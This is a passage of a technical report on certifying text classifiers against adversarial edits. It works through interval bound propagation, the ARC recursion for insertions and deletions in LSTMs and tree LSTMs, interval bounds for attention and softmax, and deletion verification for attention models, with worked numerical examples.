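A deletion shortens the text, so the edited embedding has fewer numbers than the original and the verifier can't subtract one from the other. Padding the end with zeros restores the length so the formula can be computed, but the resulting bounds can be wrong. The following counterexample is original.

Take a text of four symbols with the one-number embeddings (1, 2, 4, 8), and allow up to two deletions.

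| Deleted symbol | Padded embedding p | Corner x + 2(p − x) |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 2, 4, 8) | (1, 2, 4, 8) |
| 1st | (2, 4, 8, 0) | (3, 6, 12, −8) |
| 2nd | (1, 4, 8, 0) | (1, 6, 12, −8) |
| 3rd | (1, 2, 8, 0) | (1, 2, 12, −8) |
| 4th | (1, 2, 4, 0) | (1, 2, 4, −8) |

The third entry of every corner is 4 or 12, so every point in the hull has a third entry of at least 4. But the specification allows deleting the first two symbols, which gives (4, 8, 0, 0). Its third entry is 0, so the hull does not contain it.

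This can produce a false certificate. Suppose a classifier answers "positive" whenever the third entry is above 2. The lower bound of 4 would certify "positive" for the whole perturbation space, but the classifier gives (4, 8, 0, 0) the other label. A larger stretching factor wouldn't help, because no single deletion lowers the third entry, so stretching further in the same directions can't lower it.

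The proof fails for deletions at step 3. Deleting the first symbol alone changes the embedding by (1, 2, 4, −8), and deleting the second alone changes it by (0, 2, 4, −8). Adding both changes to the original gives (2, 6, 12, −8), which lies in the hull but isn't the embedding of the text with both deletions. Each deletion shifts every symbol to its right, so it affects more than the positions it replaces, and its effect depends on whether another deletion has already happened. Insertions have the same problem.

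An ordinary box with one interval per position stays sound here if its intervals allow for the shift. After at most two deletions, the third position can hold the third symbol, the fourth symbol or padding, which gives the interval [0, 8]. That interval contains the 0, but the box also includes many combinations that no deletions produce.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran into the same limit when they adapted the 2019 method to edit distance. They could rescale the set of single edits for substitutions, but not for insertions and deletions, so their interval baseline works only at a distance of one, where no rescaling is needed. They run every edited text through the convolution and the pooling layer, then take the box around the outputs. These outputs have the same size for texts of any length because the pooling layer sums over all positions. The largest set contained 33,742 texts on SST-2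 and 85,686 on AG News, compared with a few hundred for the keyboard typos of 2019. Verification took slightly longer than running the whole classifier on every text.

### The first layer and the layers after it

Even for length-preserving rules, the first layer has to be affine, because checking only the corners can give wrong bounds for other functions. For example, suppose two positions have the value 0, a substitution can raise either of them to 1, and the budget is two. The corners are (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the product of the two positions is 0 at all of them. Making both substitutions gives the point (1, 1), where the product is 1.

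Replacing the hull with its bounding box before the first layer would be sound, but it would lose the hull's advantage. For the ten-symbol string, that box gives each position the interval [0, 2] and the sum the interval [0, 20], which is looser than the original box's [0, 10]. The advantage comes from an affine layer that combines several positions while the verifier still tracks the hull's corners.

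This excludes recurrent networks, which update an internal state after each symbol with a nonlinear function, so no affine layer reads the whole text first. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation of A3T. Huang and colleagues also exclude contextual embeddings, in which the vector for a word depends on the words around it. With these embeddings, a single substitution can change the vectors at every position, and the total change is no longer the sum of the changes from separate edits.

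After the first layer, the interval bounds no longer enforce the edit budget across the whole text. If two neurons each sum one five-symbol half of the ten-symbol string, the hull gives both the range [0, 2]. If the next layer adds them, IBP returns [0, 4], as though each half contained two edits, while the true range is [0, 2]. A 200-character text has 196 overlapping windows of five characters, and three typos can touch at most 15 of them. The interval bounds still let all 196 vary at once, each as though it contained all three typos.

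Xu and colleagues avoid this by applying the budget only once, to the final bound. They first bound the network's output from below and above by linear functions of the original embeddings, then run the dynamic programme over the whole text. The result is still not exact, because the linear functions only approximate the network.

IBP also loses precision as layers are added, because it treats the inputs to each layer as independent. Consider a layer that turns (a, b) into (a + b, a − b). Two of these in a row give (2a, 2b), so if a and b lie within ±1, the outputs lie within ±2. IBP gives ±2 after the first layer and ±4 after the second. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples IBP's interval, so after ten layers IBP gives ±1,024 when the true range is ±32.

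Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove a general version of this for networks with only linear layers. They measure tightness as the width of the best possible box divided by the width of the IBP box. In networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with depth. Training with IBP raises tightness, and their experiments show the same effect in ReLU networks.

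The improvement restricts what the network can compute. IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output push that output in the same direction or have no effect. Mao and colleagues show that if a network meeting this condition has d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in its overall weight matrix can be chosen freely. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. They offer this as an explanation for why networks trained for tight interval bounds lose accuracy on unedited inputs. Huang and colleagues kept their networks to one convolutional layer and at most a few fully connected ones, and expected deeper networks to have looser bounds.

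## Carrying insertions and deletions through a recurrent network

The dilated hull fails for insertions and deletions because they change the length of the text. A recurrent network turns a text of any length into a vector of fixed length, so a verifier can compare the vectors of texts with different lengths. ARC bounds these vectors with a recursion that follows the edits through the text symbol by symbol.

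### A state of fixed size

A recurrent network keeps a vector called its state. It starts from a fixed state h₀, usually all zeros, and updates the state after each symbol with the same function, called the cell:

hᵢ = cell(xᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

After the last symbol, one or more ordinary layers turn the final state into a score for each label. The network applies the cell twice to read "the film" and three times to read "to the film", but the final states have the same number of entries, so a verifier can enclose both states in one box.

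The networks in the ARC experiments use a cell called the LSTM (long short-term memory). Its state has two halves, a memory c and an output h. Zhang and colleagues give each half 100 numbers, so a box around a set of states consists of 200 intervals. The cell controls the memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. To read a symbol with embedding x, it does the following:

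1. Compute three gates g₁, g₂ and g₃. Each is an affine function of x and h followed by the sigmoid, an increasing function with values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute a candidate v, which is another affine function of x and h followed by tanh.
3. Update the memory: c′ = g₁c + g₂v.
4. Update the output: h′ = g₃ · tanh(c′).

The products are elementwise. The gate g₁ sets how much of the old memory remains, g₂ sets how much of the candidate enters the memory, and g₃ sets how much of the memory passes to the output.

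### Bounding a product

The two IBP rules for affine layers and increasing functions cover steps 1 and 2, but steps 3 and 4 also multiply two uncertain numbers. Jia and colleagues supplied the missing rule in their 2019 work on synonyms. If a lies in [l, u] and b lies in [l′, u′], then

- lower bound of ab = the smallest of ll′, lu′, ul′ and uu′
- upper bound of ab = the largest of ll′, lu′, ul′ and uu′

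These four corner products are enough because, with a held fixed, ab is linear in b and reaches its extremes at the ends of b's interval. The same holds with a and b exchanged. For a gate in [0.2, 0.6] and a memory entry in [−1, 2], the corner products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.6 and 1.2, so the product lies in [−0.6, 1.2].

An interval version of the LSTM cell then takes a box for the symbol and a box for the state. It applies the affine rule four times, applies sigmoid or tanh to the endpoints of each resulting interval, and uses the product rule for g₁c, g₂v and g₃ · tanh(c′). The output box contains every new state the cell could produce from any symbol and state in the input boxes. ARC uses this interval cell as Jia and colleagues defined it.

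Jia and colleagues ran the interval cell once per word, with a box around each word's synonyms, and left insertions and deletions for later work. A deletion breaks this scheme because it shifts every later word.

### The recursion

Many strings in a perturbation space share a prefix. For example, "to the movie" and "to the film" both begin with "to the", so a verifier can compute the network's state after "to the" once and reuse it, a technique called memoisation. The hard part is finding the shared work without first listing all the strings.

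Imagine an editor who reads the original text from left to right and writes the edited text, which the network processes as it appears. ARC groups the possible states by three quantities:

- i, the number of symbols that the editor has written
- j, the number of symbols that the editor has read
- k = (k₁, …, kₙ), the number of times that the editor has applied each rule

Let H(i, j, k) be the set of states the network can be in after reading a string of length i that the editor can make from the first j symbols by applying each rule r exactly kᵣ times. Zhang and colleagues index the sets the same way, but write the third index as a specification with reduced budgets.

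The recursion comes from asking what the editor did last. The rules act on substrings that don't overlap, so the j-th symbol of the original was either copied or was the last symbol of exactly one match. This gives two sources for H(i, j, k):

- **Copying.** The editor copied xⱼ. The earlier state was in H(i − 1, j − 1, k), and the network then read xⱼ.
- **Completing a rule.** The editor applied some rule r, which matches the last sᵣ symbols read and writes tᵣ symbols. The earlier state was in H(i − tᵣ, j − sᵣ, k − eᵣ), where k − eᵣ means k with the count for rule r lowered by one. The network then read one of the strings that the rule allows.

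H(i, j, k) is the union of the states reached by copying and by every rule that matches at this point. The recursion starts from H(0, 0, 0) = {h₀}, and every other set with i = j = 0 is empty. For a text of N symbols, the set of final states is the union of H(i, N, k) over all lengths i and all counts k within the budgets.

The following table shows how far each kind of step moves the editor, where the set it uses is located, and how many times the network must run its cell.

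| Last step | Read (s) | Written (t) | Draws on position | Cell runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a word | 1 | 1 | (i − 1, j − 1) | 1 |
| Substitute a word | 1 | 1 | (i − 1, j − 1) | 1 |
| Delete a word | 1 | 0 | (i, j − 1) | 0 |
| Duplicate a word | 1 | 2 | (i − 2, j − 1) | 2 |
| Swap two neighbours | 2 | 2 | (i − 2, j − 2) | 2 |
| "one of the most" → "the most" | 4 | 2 | (i − 2, j − 4) | 2 |

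A deletion takes the least computation of any edit because the network reads no new word, and the old states carry over to the next position in the original. A swap or a duplication outputs two words, and the sets H leave out the states after the first. This matters only for networks that use intermediate states as well as the final one, such as networks with attention.

A rule that matches the empty string would have s = 0 and leave j unchanged. The recursion should still terminate, since each use of such a rule depends on a set with a smaller count. The induction in the ARC paper requires only that i, j or the remaining budget decrease, so it appears to cover such a rule, although Zhang and colleagues don't discuss this case.

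### Most of the sets are empty

Three indices might suggest a very large table. For a 26-word sentence with up to two deletions and two synonym swaps, there are 27 values of i, 27 of j and 9 combinations of counts, which makes 6,561 sets. Almost all of them are empty, because the rule counts fix the length of an edited text, and the same holds for any part of it. A set can therefore contain a state only if

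i = j + k₁(t₁ − s₁) + … + kₙ(tₙ − sₙ).

After two deletions and one duplication, for instance, i must equal j − 1. Since j and k determine i, at most 27 × 9 = 243 of the 6,561 sets can be non-empty.

If every rule is a substitution, i always equals j. ARC's table then has one entry for each combination of position and number of substitutions. Zhang and colleagues point out that this table matches the dynamic programme Xu and colleagues used for synonyms in 2020.

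### From sets to intervals

The recursion avoids repeated work, but the sets themselves still grow with the number of strings. ARC therefore replaces each set H(i, j, k) with a box Ĥ(i, j, k) and changes the recursion in three places:

- The interval cell replaces the ordinary cell.
- A single box replaces the set of strings that a rule allows. If "movie" can become "film" or "movies", the network reads one box that contains both embeddings.
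- The join replaces the union.

In symbols, with ⊔ for the join,

Ĥ(i, j, k) = cell^(xⱼ, Ĥ(i − 1, j − 1, k)) ⊔ cell^(Zᵣ, Ĥ(i − tᵣ, j − sᵣ, k − eᵣ)) ⊔ …,

where cell^ is the interval cell and Zᵣ is the box around the strings that rule r can write here. There is one such term for every rule that matches and has a count of at least one. Terms that draw on an empty set drop out.

A word with eight synonyms needs no more cell runs than a word with one, because each word's synonyms go into a single box. The box for a substitution leaves out the original word, which the copying term already covers. The boxes lose a little information when a replacement has two or more words. For example, if a rule can produce "motion picture" or "feature film", the boxes also allow "motion film" and "feature picture".

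### A worked example

Take the text "to the movie" and allow one deletion of "to" or "the" and one change of "movie" to "film". Let the state be a single number that starts at 0, with the made-up cell

h′ = 0.5h + x

and the embeddings to = 1, the = 2, movie = 4 and film = 5. Each row of the next table fixes the number of edits so far, and each column gives the box after the editor has read one more word.

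| Deletions | Changes | After "to" | After "to the" | After "to the movie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | [1, 1] | [2.5, 2.5] | [5.25, 5.25] |
| 1 | 0 | [0, 0] | [1, 2] | [4.5, 5] |
| 0 | 1 | empty | empty | [6.25, 6.25] |
| 1 | 1 | empty | empty | [5.5, 6] |

The entry [1, 2] is the first one that needs a join. There are two ways to reach the end of "to the" with exactly one deletion:

- Delete "to", which leaves the state at 0, and then copy "the". This gives 0.5 · 0 + 2 = 2.
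- Copy "to", which gives the state 1, and then delete "the". The state stays at 1.

The next word turns [1, 2] into 0.5 · [1, 2] + 4 = [4.5, 5] if the editor copies "movie", and into 0.5 · [1, 2] + 5 = [5.5, 6] if the editor changes it to "film". Joining the four entries in the last column gives the final bound [4.5, 6.25].

Running the network on all six strings confirms this bound:

| String | Final state |
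|---|---|
| to the movie | 5.25 |
| the movie | 5 |
| to movie | 4.5 |
| to the film | 6.25 |
| the film | 6 |
| to film | 5.5 |

The smallest state is 4.5 and the largest is 6.25, so the bound is exact here. Reading the six strings separately takes 14 cell runs, and sharing prefixes cuts this to 9. ARC needs 7 runs of the interval cell, each taking about as much computation as two ordinary runs, so it saves no computation on a three-word text.

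### Soundness

Theorem 4.2 of the ARC paper states that the final box contains the final state of every string in the perturbation space. The proof has two parts.

The first is about strings and shows that the recursion on sets produces exactly the states it should. Any string that the editor can write with counts k from the first j symbols ends with either a copied symbol or a completed rule. Removing that last step leaves a string that belongs to an earlier set. By induction, the earlier sets are correct, so the new one is too. Every string within the budgets has some combination of counts, so joining over all combinations includes them all.

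The second part shows by induction that each box Ĥ(i, j, k) contains every state in H(i, j, k). This holds at the start because the first box contains only h₀. Now suppose it holds for every earlier box. Each state in H(i, j, k) is computed from an earlier state and the last symbols, all of which lie in their boxes. The interval cell is sound, so its output box contains the new state, and the join can only enlarge that box.

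IBP then propagates the final box through the remaining layers to get an upper bound on the loss. Zhang and colleagues define the loss to be negative when the label is correct and positive when it isn't. If the upper bound is negative, no allowed string changes the label.

### Cost

For each position j and each combination of counts, ARC performs at most one copying step and one step for each rule. Zhang and colleagues give the total number of cell evaluations as

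O(N · n · δ₁ × … × δₙ),

where N is the length of the text and n is the number of rules. They treat the lengths of the rules' outputs as constants. The 26-word sentence, which has 11 stop words, allows 8,107 strings. At each word, ARC needs at most two interval runs (one to copy and one to substitute) for each of the 9 combinations, or 468 in all. Running the network on each string separately would take about 200,000 ordinary cell runs.

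The formula understates the size of the table for specifications with many small budgets, because the table has a factor of δ + 1 for each rule, not δ. For the film-review rules, the product of the budgets is 2, but the table has 48 combinations of counts at every position. Since δ + 1 is at most 2δ, big-O notation can ignore the difference for a fixed number of rules, but each additional rule at least doubles the table. The computation ARC needs therefore grows linearly with the length of the text but exponentially with the number of rules.

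### Where the bounds become loose

The worked example is exact because its cell is unusually simple. The state is one number, and h′ always increases with both h and x, so the ends of every interval come from real strings. LSTM states have many entries, and their cells multiply numbers that depend on each other, so their intervals can include values that no real string produces.

Adding a gate to the toy cell shows the effect of a product:

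h′ = g · h + x, where g = 1 − h/4.

The gate keeps less of the state when the state is large, and it lies between 0 and 1 for every state that the cell uses here. After one deletion, the state is again either 1 (from "to") or 2 (from "the"), so the box is [1, 2]. When the network reads "movie", the two real cases are:

- h = 1 gives g = 0.75 and h′ = 0.75 + 4 = 4.75
- h = 2 gives g = 0.5 and h′ = 1 + 4 = 5

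The interval cell bounds g by [0.5, 0.75] and h by [1, 2]. The products of their endpoints are 0.5, 1, 0.75 and 1.5, so the cell bounds h′ by [4.5, 5.5], which is four times as wide as the true range. The upper bound comes from pairing g = 0.75 with h = 2, but g is 0.75 only when h is 1.

The true final states of the six strings lie between 4.75 and 6, and ARC's bound is [4.5, 6.5]. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever the state is above 4.6 gives all six strings the same label, but the proof fails because ARC's bound includes states below 4.6.

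Slack of this kind passes from each word to the next. If a cell multiplies the old state by a number w, it also multiplies any excess width in the state by |w| at each step. Over ten words, the excess shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size if w = 0.5 and grows by a factor of about 58 if w = 1.5. An LSTM's forget gate g₁ is always below 1, which helps limit this growth, but the gate itself depends on the uncertain output h.

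Jia and colleagues suggest that this build-up may explain their results on IMDB film reviews. Their LSTM reached a certified accuracy of 63.0% against unlimited synonym substitution, compared with 74.2% for their convolutional network. However, a search for substitutions that cause errors lowered the LSTM's accuracy only to 64.7%, so certification can have failed on only a few robust reviews. The loose bounds probably did their harm during training, by restricting what the network could learn.

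A second experiment by Jia and colleagues shows that certified training can teach an LSTM to retain information over several steps. The network reads 3 to 10 words and decides whether the first and last are the same, while every word in between may change to any other word in the vocabulary. It therefore has to retain the first word through as many as eight arbitrary words. The trained network reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences. The task is synthetic and the sequences are short, so the result doesn't show how well this works for full reviews.

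Another option is to bound the products more tightly. *DiffRNN* (2020) describes how the verifier POPQORN uses gradient descent to find two sloping planes that enclose a product such as sigmoid(x) · tanh(y). *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) derives planes for the same products. Like zonotopes, planes keep some of the dependence that intervals lose, but they take more computation.

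Splitting an interval is a third way to reduce the slack. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) describes a method for plain recurrent networks that splits a neuron's interval at zero when a proof fails, then tries to prove each half separately. It starts with the neurons that seem to matter most to the output and, among those, with the earliest steps, because an error there feeds into every later step. The method assumes fixed-length sequences with small numerical noise, so it doesn't cover deletions by itself.

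The same idea works on the toy cell. Split [1, 2] into [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2]:

| State before "movie" | Gate | Product | State after "movie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1.5] | [0.625, 0.75] | [0.625, 1.125] | [4.625, 5.125] |
| [1.5, 2] | [0.5, 0.625] | [0.75, 1.25] | [4.75, 5.25] |

Together the halves give [4.625, 5.25] instead of [4.5, 5.5]. The lower end is now above 4.6, and since "film" only adds 1 to each state, the proof succeeds. Each split requires a second run of the cell, and repeated splits multiply the number of runs. Combining this kind of splitting with ARC's table is original analysis that Lin and Hong did not test.

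### Why the counts stay separate

ARC could use a much smaller table if it joined all the states at the same position j, whatever edits led to them. The bounds would still be sound, but they would no longer reflect the edit budget. A joined box doesn't record whether the one permitted deletion has already been used, so the verifier would have to allow another deletion at every word.

With the first toy cell, this version gives the boxes [0, 1] after "to", [0, 2.5] after "to the" and [4, 6.25] at the end. The lower bound of 4 in the last box is the state for the one-word text "movie", which requires two deletions. In the 26-word sentence, the merged table would cover the deletion of all 11 stop words. Keeping separate counts prevents these extra deletions because a rule with a budget of one has no set with a count of two.

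An error in ARC's original code gives a rough measure of how much certified accuracy falls when the analysis includes strings that exceed the edit budget. Zhang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Robust Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Software* (2024), reports that the duplication code included some cases with three duplications when the budget was two. For a specification allowing up to two duplications and two synonym swaps, correcting the error raised one LSTM's certified accuracy from 55.4% to 58.7%. The network didn't change, and its exhaustive accuracy was 64.0%, so the error accounted for more than a third of the original gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy.

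That error only added strings, so every certificate issued before the correction was still valid. An error that left strings out could have produced false certificates, and the soundness theorem would not rule it out because it covers the equations, not the code. A separate checker can help guard against such errors. In the system by George and colleagues, a checker in Lean recomputes the interval at each step from the intervals it depends on, and rejects any claimed bound that is tighter than its own. ARC's table has a similar structure, since each box depends only on earlier ones. A checker for it would also have to determine independently which rules match at each position, because missing strings would come from errors in that matching.

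Keeping the counts separate can also help after the last word. ARC joins the final boxes for all the counts before running the remaining layers. Suppose a state has two entries, and the unedited text leads to (0, 2) while one edit leads to (2, 0). The entries add up to 2 in both cases, but the joined box allows any sum from 0 to 4. Running the remaining layers on each box separately would keep the sum exact. This requires one extra pass through a small network for each combination of counts, and the soundness argument still holds. This suggestion is based on the equations and is not part of the published method.

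### Reading the text in both directions

A bidirectional LSTM reads the text from left to right with one cell and from right to left with another, and the classifier uses the results of both. ARC handles the forward pass as before. For the backward pass, Zhang and colleagues reverse the text and the rules. A reversed rule matches a substring if the original rule matches that substring read backwards, and its replacements are the original replacements written backwards.

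A rule that deletes a word or replaces it with a single synonym is the same whether the network reads the text forward or backward. When the text is read backward, the keyboard insertion "m" → "mk" becomes "m" → "km", and the rule that shortens "one of the most" to "the most" becomes one that shortens "most the of one" to "most the".

The same proof shows that the bounds on each pass are sound, but bounding the two passes separately can combine the forward state from one edit with the backward state from another. This can happen, for example, with "to the movie" under one deletion and no other edits, when both directions use the cell h′ = 0.5h + x.

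| String | Forward state | Backward state | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| to the movie | 5.25 | 3 | 8.25 |
| the movie | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| to movie | 4.5 | 3 | 7.5 |

The forward states lie in [4.5, 5.25] and the backward states in [3, 4]. Adding these intervals gives [7.5, 9.25]. The upper end is the sum of the forward state of the unedited text and the backward state of "the movie".

The verifier can reduce this mixing by adding only boxes with the same counts. The unedited text then gives 5.25 + 3 = 8.25, and the texts with one deletion give [4.5, 5] + [3, 4] = [7.5, 9]. Their join is [7.5, 9], which is exact here. In general, some mixing remains, because two texts with the same counts can still have edits in different places. This pairing is also original analysis.

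### Networks that read a parse tree

A tree LSTM processes a sentence along its parse tree, which groups words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. The leaves are words. At each inner node, the LSTM cell combines the states of the node's two children into one. The state at the root represents the whole sentence.

Here ARC doesn't need i or j, since a node of the tree already identifies a part of the original text. It needs only the counts. Let H(v, k) be the set of states that node v can have when each rule r has applied exactly kᵣ times to the words below it. If v has children v₁ and v₂, the edits counted in k must be divided between them:

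H(v, k) is the set of all combinations of a state from H(v₁, k′) and a state from H(v₂, k − k′), for every k′ from 0 to k.

With a budget of one deletion, for instance, the deletion may fall under the left child or the right child. The recursion covers both cases but never deletes under both children at once. As before, the verifier replaces sets with boxes, unions with joins, and the cell with its interval version.

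The three word rules change the tree in different ways:

- A synonym replaces the word at a leaf.
- A duplication turns a leaf into a small node with two copies of the word as its children. If h is the word's state, the new state is the cell's combination of h with itself.
- A deletion removes a leaf, and its sibling takes the place of their parent. In the phrase "the movie", deleting "the" means that the node for the phrase passes on the state of "movie" alone.

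Deletions need an extra step because they can remove a whole phrase. Zhang and colleagues call a subtree deletable if it contains only stop words and its size is within the deletion budget. With a budget of two, for example, the editor can remove a subtree that contains just "to the". If v₁ is deletable, H(v, k) also includes the states of v₂ with k reduced by the number of deletions needed to remove v₁, and likewise with the children exchanged. Deleting both children deletes v itself, so the recursion handles that case at v's parent.

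The tree version takes more computation because it has to cover every way of dividing the edits between a node's two children. For a budget of two, totals of 0, 1 and 2 edits can be divided in one, two and three ways, which makes six combinations. Two rules with budgets of two each give 6 × 6 = 36 combinations at every inner node, compared with 9 boxes per word in the left-to-right version. Zhang and colleagues give the total as O(size of the tree × (δ₁ × … × δₙ)²) cell evaluations, which is still proportional to the length of the sentence but grows with the square of the product of the budgets.

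## What attention and transformers add

ARC relies on recurrent networks condensing the text processed so far into a fixed-size state. A network with attention can instead use information from every position in the text. Transformers, the networks behind today's large language models, consist mainly of attention layers. Verifying them requires interval rules for two new operations, softmax and the dot product of two uncertain vectors, and a way to handle edits that change the number of positions.

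### Interval bounds for attention

An attention layer computes two vectors, a key and a value, for every position in the text. It takes the dot product of each key with a query vector, which gives one score per position. The softmax function turns the scores s₁, …, sₙ into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)).

The attention weights are positive and add up to 1, and the layer outputs the weighted average of the values. In a transformer's self-attention layers, each position also has its own query, so it gets its own average. Queries, keys and values are affine functions of the vectors at each position, so the usual affine rule bounds them.

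Jia and colleagues also derived the remaining rules. For the dot product of two uncertain vectors, bound each pair of entries with the four corner products and add up the results. For softmax, a weight is largest when its own score is as high as possible and all the others are as low as possible:

- upper bound of aⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / (exp(uⱼ) + sum of exp(lᵣ) over the other positions)
- lower bound of aⱼ = exp(lⱼ) / (exp(lⱼ) + sum of exp(uᵣ) over the other positions)

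Suppose three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2, and every score lies in [0, 1]. Each weight then lies between 1/(1 + 2e) ≈ 0.155 and e/(e + 2) ≈ 0.576. These bounds are exact for each weight on its own, but interval arithmetic treats the weights as independent, so it allows all three to be high at once even though they must add up to 1. As a result, it bounds the output by [0.47, 1.73], while the true range is [0.64, 1.36].

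*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) shows how to compute the true range quickly. The average is smallest when the positions with the m smallest values get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest, for some m from 0 to n. Trying every m therefore gives the exact minimum. In the example, the four candidates are 1, 0.64, 0.73 and 1, so the minimum is 0.64. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no sound method can do better if it knows only the score intervals and fixed coefficients for the values. On small attention networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the new rule raised the certified share of correctly classified images from 20.3% to 77.8% at one noise level. With all ten digits and less noise, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

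The remaining slack comes from information that the score intervals leave out. A word's key and value come from the same embedding, but if the word may be "movie" or "film", the bounds also cover the key of "film" combined with the value of "movie". A similar problem arises when a position attends to itself. If the query and key both equal x in [−1, 1], their product x² lies in [0, 1], but the interval product rule gives [−1, 1].

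### Recurrent networks with attention

Some recurrent networks apply attention to the states after every word instead of classifying from the final state alone. ARC's table leaves out the states in the middle of a replacement. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the gap with the text "to the" and a rule that swaps two neighbouring words, with a budget of one. The network reads either "to the" or "the to", so its state after one word follows either "to" or "the". The table stores only the state after "to", so a verifier that used the table to bound attention could issue a false certificate.

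The ARC paper handles this in an appendix by adding a second table, G, that also covers half-written replacements. For a rule that writes t symbols, G includes the states after each symbol. Joining the entries for a given length over all positions and edit counts gives one box for the network's state at that step. The number of cell evaluations grows by a factor equal to the length of the longest replacement.

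The published equations for G build new entries from earlier entries of G, including those where an edit is incomplete. For "to the movie", this allows an edit sequence to write "the", abandon the rest of the swap and then copy "movie", although no allowed string begins with "the movie". The bounds remain sound, but the extra state makes them wider than necessary. A verifier can avoid it by starting every step from the main table H, which holds only states where every edit is complete. This fix and the next point are original analysis.

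The verifier also has to handle texts of different lengths when it bounds attention. If a deletion can shorten a text from three words to two, the third state exists for some strings and not for others. A missing position contributes nothing to the sum in the softmax formula, so the verifier has to use 0 instead of exp(l₃) as the lower bound on the third position's contribution. The bounds still allow combinations of states from different strings, such as the first state of "the to" with the second state of "to the". The ARC paper reports no experiments on networks with attention.

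### Deleting words from an attention model

Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, verified deletions in a network that has attention but no recurrent layers. The network, called the decomposable attention model, reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. It works in four steps:

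1. Transform each word's embedding with a small network, and score every pair of words from the two sentences by a dot product.
2. For each word, take the attention-weighted average of the words in the other sentence.
3. Feed each word and its average into a second small network G, and add up the outputs over each sentence.
4. Compute a score for each label from the two sums.

The model has no position codes, and a word's embedding doesn't depend on its neighbours. Deleting a word therefore leaves the embeddings of all the others unchanged.

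The specification is different from the one in the rest of this report. Removing words can change the correct answer, so Welbl and colleagues do not require the label to stay the same. They require that the probability of the original label must not rise when words disappear:

P(ŷ | x′) ≤ P(ŷ | x) for every x′ that deletions can produce from x,

where ŷ is the label that the model gives to x. The rule targets models that rely on a few telltale words. In one example, deleting words from the premise "A little boy in a blue shirt holding a toy" raised the model's confidence from 86.4% to 91.9%. For a fifth of the test inputs in SNLI, a large collection of such sentence pairs, it was possible to delete at least 78% of the premise without lowering the confidence. The rule has exceptions, since removing a word like "somewhat" could reasonably make a model more confident, but Welbl and colleagues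 found such words to be very rare in their data.

For a single deletion, the attention weights have an exact formula. The remaining scores don't change, so each remaining weight is simply divided by 1 − aᵣ, where aᵣ is the weight of the deleted word. Take three words with weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and give them the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and 4:

| Deleted word | Remaining weights | Average |
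|---|---|---|
| none | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 2.75 |
| 1st | 1/3, 2/3 | 3.33 |
| 2nd | 1/3, 2/3 | 3 |
| 3rd | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 |

The verifier computes these averages exactly for each position, then takes the smallest and largest value of each entry, which here gives [1.5, 3.33]. Ordinary IBP then propagates the bounds through the remaining layers.

With several deletions, the number of subsets grows too fast for this approach, so Welbl and colleagues use bounds that hold for any number of deletions. An average of the remaining words lies between the smallest and largest embedding values, which gives [1, 4] in the example. Every output of G is positive, so each deletion makes the sums in step 3 smaller. Each sum is at least its smallest term, when only that word remains, and at most the full sum minus the smallest term, when only that word is deleted. For the terms 1, 2 and 4, that gives [1, 6].

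These bounds are the same whether the user allows two deletions or forty. A version with a budget of δ deletions is possible, although this is original analysis and not part of the paper. The sum in step 3 can fall by at most the total of its δ largest terms. For the average, let cⱼ be the embedding values and aⱼ the original weights. Then λ is a valid lower bound if the sum of aⱼ(cⱼ − λ) over all words is at least zero after removing its δ largest positive terms. A simple search finds the largest such λ, which is 1.5 for the example with one deletion, as in the table.

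On SNLI, certified training, which trains the network on interval bounds, raised the share of test inputs that were both correctly classified and verified from 2.8% to 18.4%, while ordinary accuracy fell from 77.2% to 75.5%. A heuristic search found no violation for 19.3% of inputs that the certified-trained network classified correctly, measured as a share of all test inputs. Verification therefore missed at most one percentage point of robust inputs, and the network's predictions violated the specification on most inputs. On MNLI, a more varied collection, certified training raised the verified share from 7.8% to 17.4%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%.

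On sequences of up to 12 tokens, which are short enough to try every deletion, the results are less favourable to certified training. Certified training produced a network that satisfied the rule on 20.7% of inputs, and the verifier could prove this for 19.3% of all inputs. Training on violations found by search produced the network that satisfied the rule most often, on 31.9% of inputs, but the verifier's interval bounds could prove this for only 5.1% of all inputs.

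Verifying 300 inputs took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for just running the model. Exhaustive search took almost 13 hours, even with a cap of 200,000 runs per input.

### Transformers with a fixed number of words

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, built what they describe as the first verifier for transformers. The user picks some positions in the text, and the embedding at each of those positions may move by up to a distance ε. The verifier bounds every neuron between two linear functions of the uncertain embeddings, which keeps some of the dependence that intervals lose. For a product xy with x in [l, u] and y in [l′, u′], it uses two planes:

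- lower bound: l′x + ly − ll′
- upper bound: u′x + ly − lu′

The lower bound follows from expanding (x − l)(y − l′) ≥ 0, and the upper bound from expanding (x − l)(u′ − y) ≥ 0. Softmax also needs a division, so the verifier first bounds 1/y and then treats the division as multiplication by 1/y.

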